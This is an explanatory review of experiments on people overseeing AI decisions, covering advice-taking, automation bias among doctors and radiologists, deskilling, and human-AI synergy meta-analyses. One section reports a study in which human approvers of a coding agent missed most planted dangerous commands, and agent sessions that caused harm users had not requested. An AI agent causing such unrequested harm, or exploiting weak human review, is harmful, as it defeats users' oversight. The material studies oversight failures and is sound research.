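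More recent experiments also find that people underweight AI advice, but their results differ on whether its source matters. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants gave AI recommendations too little weight relative to their own opinions, and revised their beliefs in much the same way when the recommendations supposedly came from a human. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* describes an experiment in which students estimated how much of a fake news article a human had written. They relied on ChatGPT more than on fellow students but, in sessions held in 2025, less than on linguistic experts. People may rank advisers by how much they expect each to know, in which case the effect of labelling advice "AI" depends on which other adviser it is compared with.

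When people have several advisers, giving each one a low weight can be reasonable. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants who received recommendations from two AI systems gave their own first estimate about a third of the weight. That would be the best weight if all three estimates were equally accurate and independent.

People can also say they trust a chatbot's advice and still not act on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of £97 to give to charity after talking to a language model, after talking to another person, or without advice. They found the language model more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. When the researchers asked the model what it would do, it gave the full £97 in all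 20 attempts. There is no right amount to donate, so the result does not show that participants relied on the model too little.

Some people discount advice by not asking for it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that participants requested an AI's advice much less often when money depended on their answers. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people's use of AI advice depends on their confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. If higher stakes make people prefer their own judgement, they may not ask for advice when it could help them most.

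But a chatbot that argues for a choice can be very persuasive. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. The share choosing the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade had significantly less influence. Results like these help explain why, in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) consider excessive reliance the more urgent problem with language models.

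### When the final say leads to too little reliance

The final say costs accuracy when a person discounts an adviser that is much better than she is. For two unbiased, independent estimates, she does worse than if she had simply adopted the advice whenever her weight on it is below

(σₚ² − σₐ²) / (σₚ² + σₐ²)

Someone who habitually gives advice a weight of 0.3 would be more accurate adopting it outright once the adviser's typical error is less than about 73 per cent of her own. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold rises to about 86 per cent, because her own estimate adds less information. A habit that does no harm with a mediocre system therefore leaves her much less accurate than the advice as the system improves, unless she notices the improvement and raises the weight.

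This is most likely to happen to experienced people who are confident in their own judgement and look at the same evidence as the system. The national security professionals and the radiologists both fit part of that description. Many experiments ask people to record an estimate before they see the advice, which may make them cling to it, so the results could exaggerate how much an officer would discount a score at the top of her file. But most of the radiologists read each X-ray only once, with any AI probabilities shown alongside it, and they still gained nothing on average.

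Discounting advice is much easier to defend when the person has information that the system lacks, as the radiologists did when they could read the clinical history. It also limits the damage from bad advice. If the software overvalues a house by €50,000, an officer who values the house correctly and gives the software a weight of 0.3 will be wrong by only €15,000, even if she never notices the software's mistake.

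## Does the person with the final say catch the machine's mistakes?

People with the final say catch some of a machine's mistakes, but in most experiments they miss many and also change right answers to wrong ones, so they can make a good system's decisions worse. Expertise and training don't reliably prevent this. People who approve an AI's actions all day also seem to check them less and less, although it is much less certain that long use of AI makes them less skilled.

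### What a fail-safe needs

Suppose the bank's software approves a loan because it has misread the applicant's income. To stop the loan, the officer has to notice that something is wrong with this file, one of dozens that day. She has to know better than the software, perhaps because she has seen the payslips. She also needs the time to check, the authority to overrule the software and a reason to do so. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues give a similar list in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) and add that reviewers should know how often the system errs.

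If any of the five conditions fails, the loan goes out. If each held 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the officer would stop only about a third of the software's errors (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

The officer will also sometimes override a correct answer. Suppose the software gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. The officer corrects 40 per cent of these, or 20, but overrides 3 per cent of the 950 right answers, which adds 28.5 errors on average. The total rises from 50 to 58.5. If the software gets 200 cases wrong, the same officer, correcting and overriding at the same rates, lowers the total to 144.

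| Software's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |

Let *e* be the share of cases the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the officer corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that she spoils. She reduces the number of errors only when *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*, which is the same as

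*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

The threshold for this officer is 0.03 / 0.43, or about 7 per cent. If the software's error rate is below that, the bank would make fewer mistakes without her.

Better software makes it harder for a reviewer to improve the results, because it leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If the software errs in 1 per cent of cases and she catches 40 per cent of those errors, spoiling about one right answer in 250 is enough to cancel the benefit. She may also catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves, since those that remain are probably less obvious and she has less reason to look for them.

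If an upgrade cuts the software's errors from 200 to 50, the share of her overrides that are right falls from 77 per cent to 41 per cent, even though her skill has not changed. A manager at the bank who tracked that figure could easily conclude that she had become careless.

The calculation assumes a yes-or-no decision, in which overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. It also treats all errors as equally bad. In the case with 50 errors, the officer would still be worth having if the errors she corrects cost the bank, on average, more than about 1.4 times as much as those she adds. People who defend human oversight often expect the reviewer to prevent disastrous errors, even if she doesn't improve every decision.

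### A reviewer who knows no more than the machine

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people intervene more when a recommendation is badly wrong. Their 292 participants, more than half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, did the test-score task used by Dietvorst and colleagues. Before each of four blocks of five students, participants chose whether to receive recommendations from an algorithm or from an earlier participant. They read that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers used only human estimates within 2 percentiles of the algorithm's.

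The researchers randomly assigned 108 people to delegate, so the recommendation automatically became their answer. The other 184 saw the recommendation already filled in and could submit it or change it freely. In this second group, 40 per cent of recommendations came from the source the person had not chosen.

People who had to delegate chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and people who could make changes chose it 7 percentage points more often (p = 0.01). The alternative was another person's estimate, not the participant's own, so this rise cannot be compared with the larger ones in the earlier forecasting experiments.

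Being able to make changes left people slightly less accurate but more confident. Their answers were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, about 3 per cent worse than the 17.4 for people who delegated (p = 0.04). Their confidence was 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who delegated.

People with the final say changed 63 per cent of the machine's recommendations, but they changed those with large errors less often than the rest. Sele and Chugunova counted an error as large if the recommendation was at least 26 percentiles from the student's true result, which was the case for about a quarter of them. People changed 60 per cent of these recommendations and 64 per cent of the others (p = 0.02). When they made a change, they moved the recommendation by 9.6 percentiles if the error was large and by 11.3 if it was smaller (p < 0.001). Even in the right direction, a typical change to a recommendation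 with a large error would have left the answer at least 16 percentiles off.

The evidence that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the human is weaker. They were equally likely to change recommendations from either one, but when they made a change, they moved the human's about 0.9 percentiles further than the algorithm's. Final answers were off by 18.3 percentiles after the algorithm's recommendations and 17.7 after the human's, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result does not establish Sele and Chugunova's suggestion that people may find an algorithm's recommendations particularly hard to correct.

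Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to serve as an "emergency brake". However, participants had no way to identify the algorithm's large errors. They had the same nine facts about each student that the algorithm used, and nobody told them how accurate their answers had been. Most large errors in this task occur when a student does far better or worse than his profile suggests, which the profile can't reveal. The experiment is good evidence that people without extra information or expertise make a reasonable system slightly worse. A loan officer who has seen an applicant's payslips is better placed than these participants were, and Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that the result may depend on a reviewer's knowledge. They also point out that some systems use more information than any reviewer could take in, and a reviewer of such a system would be worse placed than the participants.

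Participants still wanted a person to monitor algorithms that make important decisions. Asked how often this should happen, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they gave an average answer of 75, and more than 30 per cent answered 100.

### When the evidence contradicts the AI

Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments in which people had enough evidence to recognise the AI's mistakes. In the first, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements. All seven pointed the same way, towards either guilt or innocence, though two were less clear than the others. A supposed AI rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

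Agudo and colleagues asked participants to rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. About half saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The researchers modelled this order on RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia, where officials start from the system's rating. The rest judged the case themselves first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it.

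| Case in which the AI was wrong | Judged before seeing the AI's rating | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement was right | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Right when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first made much more accurate initial judgements than the other group, because the AI had not yet misled them. Many then abandoned a correct judgement after seeing the AI's wrong rating, and the group's remaining advantage in the final decision was not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

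Only 25 of the 150 people ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong rating. Since 58 gave the right answer, the other 67 must have chosen "medium". They seem to have noticed that the AI's rating clashed with the witness statements and settled on something in between, much as people who are given a number as advice move a third of the way towards it. An audit that only counted how often people agreed with the AI's errors would have missed 67 of the 92 wrong answers.

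The AI's rating could also help. When it was right, 63 per cent of the people who saw it before judging the cases got both right, compared with 35 per cent of those who had not yet seen it.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three. Agudo and colleagues had removed the less clear witness statements, so the right verdict should have been obvious. Participants rated each case from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high). When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first gave an average of 18, and people who had already seen the AI's rating gave 28. When the evidence pointed to guilt and the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 80 and 71 respectively. Most people were still on the correct side of the scale, but seeing the AI's rating first moved them towards its mistake.

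Again, judging first did little to improve the final decision. When people confirmed or changed the AI's ratings, 31 per cent of those who had judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30 per cent of the others. This time, the AI's correct ratings did not significantly affect people's own judgements.

The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, and the AI erred in a third of cases, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a court. But the experiments do show that even when people could see that the AI was probably wrong, they still let its answer weaken theirs. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between the person and the AI. They also cite a warning that a human who contributes almost nothing can create a false sense of security.

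### Doctors who received wrong advice on purpose

Wrong advice also misleads doctors, who have the expertise that these participants lacked. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

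Other doctors, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the participants' reasoning. Participants averaged 84.9 per cent with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3 per cent with the flawed set, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1 per cent with the flawed set.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because three of the six recommendations were good in both groups. If the groups did equally well on those three, diagnostic accuracy on the other three must have dropped from about 90 per cent to about 62. On that estimate, the doctors still got most of those cases right. But according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors presumably affected those who read them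 more than this estimate suggests.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed recommendations made doctors worse than they would have been on their own or only deprived them of good advice. Another experiment suggests that wrong advice can be worse than no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which accuracy was significantly lower with incorrect AI recommendations than without them.

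The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using a standard set of categories. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

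| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped mainly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of those cases. When the suggestion was right, their ratings were barely better than the beginners'.

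This seems to contradict the MIT-led experiment, in which radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, but differences between the experiments might explain it. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists a probability, which they could move towards by any amount, whereas Dratsch and colleagues showed readers a single suggested category, which they had to accept or reject. The run of ten right suggestions may also have made the readers less careful. Both findings can also be true of the same person. Someone who gives an AI too little weight overall may still give it far too much in the few cases where it is wrong, because she can't tell which those are.

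People defer more when advice is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Polished writing may also increase deference. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot at the NYU Langone hospital system in which generative AI drafted summaries of 100 hospital stays. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's drafts than of physicians' drafts, even though senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI's.

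Some of this harm is avoidable. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors in which those who saw ratings of each recommendation's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

### Whether long use of AI erodes skill

These experiments were all short. Over months or years, a reviewer who leaves most of the work to an AI might lose the skill needed to correct it. She would then catch fewer of its errors and perhaps change more of its right answers to wrong ones, even if the AI stayed the same.

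The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience.

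Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The fall of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

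Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI support. If the effect is real, earlier trials could have exaggerated how much AI improves detection, because doctors in the comparison groups may have been performing below their normal level. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to argue without checking whether the doctors in each trial had already used AI.

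The AI may not have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, argues that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. Zhou notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do much of the searching, and that it is unclear whether chance alone determined which patients had no AI.

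The patients may also have changed. The reason for the examination was not recorded in 37 per cent of cases, so the researchers could only partly adjust for such changes. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no better than before its introduction, although AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials. This also suggests that other conditions changed, because patients with fewer adenomas, or busier doctors, would explain low rates both with and without the AI.

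Two other studies found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

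| Norwegian doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's figures differed significantly from those before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues had expected doctors to learn from the AI and keep some of the improvement, but even the inexperienced group's apparent gain disappeared when the analysis adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the result is less certain for them than for the experienced doctors.

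*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 patients at one Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI.

The Norwegian and Polish margins of error overlap, so the studies don't clearly contradict each other. The Polish doctors also switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians used it for a continuous period and then stopped. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that doctors may have changed their habits instead. A doctor who is used to the AI's markings might search less carefully on days without them, but recover once the AI is gone for good. The evidence so far doesn't show that AI generally makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy.

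People may be more likely to lose skills they practise less often. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their firm removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

People who start out with AI may never acquire the skill. The same article describes a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which people have to do when they review an AI's code. However, the trial only measured what people learned from one task, so it doesn't show what happens over a career.

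### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents make this kind of review part of everyday work, because they act as well as advise. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission first. The user has the final say over each step, but may have to make that decision hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

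Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would approve just as many if 97 per cent of the commands were safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users approve without looking. The same problem affects a statistic that Agudo and colleagues cite, that officials reject only 3.2 per cent of RisCanvi's ratings.

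A better test is to plant an error and see who stops it. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

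The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code or data of their own to lose and less reason to be careful than most users. They knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful, but they didn't know what the study was measuring. Anthropic also published the figures to justify making the automated check the default. It doesn't report how often the check or the testers blocked safe commands, and a catch rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is worth having. But blocking a safe command does a programmer little harm compared with deleting a database, so missing more than 86 per cent of dangerous commands is a serious failure.

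Many users still have authority over the agent but have stopped reviewing some of its actions. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a permission request. Sixty-two per cent had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for a kind of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests turned off.

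Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each one. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

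The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect changes of mind rather than errors in the plan. But plans arrive less often than permission requests, and users can compare them with what they wanted, which they know better than the agent does. Judging whether one command among hundreds is dangerous takes more attention and often more technical knowledge, and nearly every command they check is harmless.

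## Do people advised by AI decide better than people or AI alone?

People usually decide better with AI advice than without it. But on average, people with AI advice do worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. This happens mainly when the AI is better than the person, which is true of more and more tasks.

### What to compare the result with

Suppose three banks test their loan officers and their software on past applications. The accuracies below are invented.

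| | Officer alone | Software alone | Officer advised by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 70% | 80% | 76% |
| Bank B | 70% | 80% | 84% |
| Bank C | 80% | 70% | 77% |

Bank A's officers were 6 points more accurate with the software's advice than without it, but 4 points less accurate than the software alone. This is augmentation without synergy. Bank B has both, and Bank C has neither, because the advice made its officers less accurate.

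The relevant comparison depends on what the bank would otherwise do. If the law requires an officer to decide every application, the alternative is an officer without software, and Bank A should keep its software. If Bank A could let the software decide alone, it loses 4 points by keeping the officers. Researchers can't distinguish Bank A from Bank B unless they also test the AI alone.

Comparing people advised by AI with the better of people alone or AI alone is slightly harsh on the combination. Researchers pick the better one after seeing both scores, while a bank, for example, has to choose in advance, and chance will have helped some of the winners.

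### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis mainly tests what happens when people have the final say.

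The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result into Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the standard deviation of participants' accuracy were 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 would mean the combination was 2.3 points less accurate than whatever it was compared with.

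Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but this figure may be too high, since smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when favourable results are easier to publish. They found no such pattern in the comparison with the better of the two.

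In decision tasks scored by accuracy, human-AI combinations did better than both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons, though some of those results must be due to chance.

The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose among options or gave a number (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, which were open-ended, the person and AI together averaged 0.19 above the better of the two alone. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation, and that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something includes routine work that an AI can fill in, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision. The loss was especially large for numerical estimates (−0.81 in 24 comparisons), as would be expected if people move only a third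 of the way towards advice much better than their own estimate.

### Who was better to begin with

The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, combining the two beat either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). The overall average is negative because the AI was better in 249 of the 370 comparisons.

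Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in which an AI with 73 per cent accuracy advised people on different tasks. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy on their own, barely better than chance, and 69 per cent with the AI's advice, still 4 points below the AI. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with advice.

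Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI, and the figures are consistent with that. People who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have scored 69 per cent on the reviews if they had sided with the AI in 78 per cent of disagreements. On the birds, they would have scored between 73 and 81 per cent, so the people who reached 90 must have recognised some of the AI's mistakes.

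But the same pattern can appear even if people judge advice equally well in both situations. Suppose an officer accepts half of the good advice she gets when she is wrong and a quarter of the bad advice she gets when she is right, and that she and the software err independently. If she is right 80 per cent of the time alone and the software 70 per cent, together they reach 81 per cent, which is synergy because it beats either alone. If she is right 70 per cent of the time and the software 80, together they reach 78.5 per cent, which is worse than the software alone. In the second case, she more often gets good advice when she is wrong, but she still rejects half of it.

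### Whether people had a chance to learn

Showing people an explanation of the AI's output, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason. To learn when to trust an adviser, people have to find out whether they or the adviser was right, and most of the experiments didn't give them that feedback.

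Berger and colleagues coded the design of each experiment in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. They recorded how many cases and sessions participants had, whether they could practise, whether they learned the right answer after a case, whether their pay depended on performance, and whether they saw the AI's output before or after deciding. In the typical study, people judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten of the 74 papers included feedback in any condition.

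In 236 of the 370 comparisons, people saw the AI's output while deciding, as a bank officer would with a score at the top of her file. In 114, they decided before seeing it. Only two involved a veto. All 370 came from laboratory or online experiments, none from a working hospital, court or bank.

Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy separately for experiments with and without feedback:

| Experiments | Average *g* against the better of the two | 95% credible interval |
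|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations but no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Both estimates for experiments with feedback are compatible with no synergy. The evidence that feedback makes a difference is stronger in experiments where people also saw explanations. The estimated difference in those experiments is 0.60, with a 97 per cent probability of being above zero. Across all the experiments, it is 0.34, with an 84 per cent probability of being above zero.

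This is weak evidence that feedback causes synergy. None of the experiments varied feedback, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. However, the direction of the effect held when they adjusted for each of the meta-analysis's other factors in turn. The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 comparisons, and four of the ten feedback papers used explanations.

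One of those four studies fits the proposed mechanism poorly. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed that study's data on 1,621 people who classified product reviews or answered logic questions in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. On average, people with AI advice did better than either people alone or the AI alone, but almost entirely because they deferred to the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it, so feedback had evidently not taught them to catch the AI's mistakes.

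Berger and colleagues also looked at three datasets that recorded each decision in order. People learned to side with a better AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. Learning this brings a person closer to the AI's accuracy but is not enough to exceed it.

A loan officer would find this kind of learning harder than the participants did. She may not find out for years whether a borrower defaults, and she never finds out whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

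### Experiments with language models

Today's AI is far more capable than the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments predate the leading language models and mostly used systems that sort cases into categories. In 65 of the 370 comparisons, the researchers only simulated an AI.

Average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers published in 2020 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. The margins of error were wide, but the rise gave some reason to hope that newer experiments would turn out better.

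A new meta-analysis of generative AI gives little support to that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced that loss to −0.20. Only 54 of the 451 experiments could be used for the second comparison, because the rest didn't report how the AI did alone.

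AI agents found the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. When a second AI checked samples of 30 papers, it agreed with 90 per cent of the first selection decisions and 83 per cent of the later ones, and found no wrong averages or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks used equally small samples. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so most of the models studied are probably well behind current ones.

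*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored barely higher than those without it (a median of 76 per cent against 74), although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only two eligible studies of diagnostic accuracy. The pooled estimate is too imprecise to be much use yet, since it is compatible with anything from serious harm to a very large benefit.

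The most favourable evidence comes from people who could talk to the AI. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, people were right 55.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 71 per cent and Llama 39 per cent. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 points, to above GPT-4o's own score. Talking to Llama raised it by 16 points, even though Llama alone was less accurate than people alone. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. In conversation, a person can supply a missing step or challenge an answer, and the AI may then give a response it would not have reached alone.

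However, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, used the same dataset and concluded that GPT-4o does better alone than with a person. They agree that AI raised people's accuracy, by 21 points on average, but estimate that people gave its information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, much as the radiologists in the MIT-led experiment did. A gain of 21 points over 55.5 would still put people above 71 per cent, so Kong and colleagues presumably give GPT-4o alone a higher score than Riedl and Weidmann do. Whether these conversations produced synergy therefore seems to depend on how one measures GPT-4o's accuracy alone.

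### What a growing gap implies

As AI improves, the people it advises should decide better, but they will find it harder to improve on its advice. The officer in the earlier example is right 70 per cent of the time on her own. She accepts half of the correct advice she gets when she is wrong, and a quarter of the wrong advice she gets when she is right. With software that is right 80 per cent of the time, she is right 78.5 per cent of the time, 1.5 points below the software alone. If the software improves to 95 per cent and her habits stay the same, her accuracy rises to about 83 per cent, which is about 12 points below the software alone.

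She could accept more advice. To beat the 80 per cent software while still accepting a quarter of its bad advice, she would need to accept more than 56 per cent of its good advice. With the 95 per cent software, she would need to accept about 91 per cent. Few people could accept advice that often and still be as good at spotting the bad advice.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people could improve on the answers of GPT-5-mini, a small model no longer near the frontier. On questions testing knowledge, reading, reasoning and the detection of deception, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the majority answer of a few people was right 49.9 per cent of the time. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right about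 78 per cent of the time. An automatic rule that chose between them based on their confidence reached only 69.3 per cent, partly because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where the model was least sure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. The model alone scored 37.7 per cent, a difference of less than one question out of 122. People improved significantly only where the model's suggestions were correct.

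In some tasks, even the best human may add nothing to what an AI can do alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in forecasting the success of new ventures. Combining the best human's predictions with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than using Gemini's alone. The researchers combined the predictions statistically, so the result does not show how well the two would have done by working together.

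A person and an AI can in principle decide better together than either would alone, even if one is much more accurate than the other. In their mathematical model, Kong and colleagues show that a person who correctly weighs her own judgment and the AI's advice is always at least as accurate as the better of the two. She is strictly more accurate unless the AI's evidence already includes all of hers. An officer who has seen payslips that the software has not could therefore improve on excellent software, as long as she follows it on nearly everything else.

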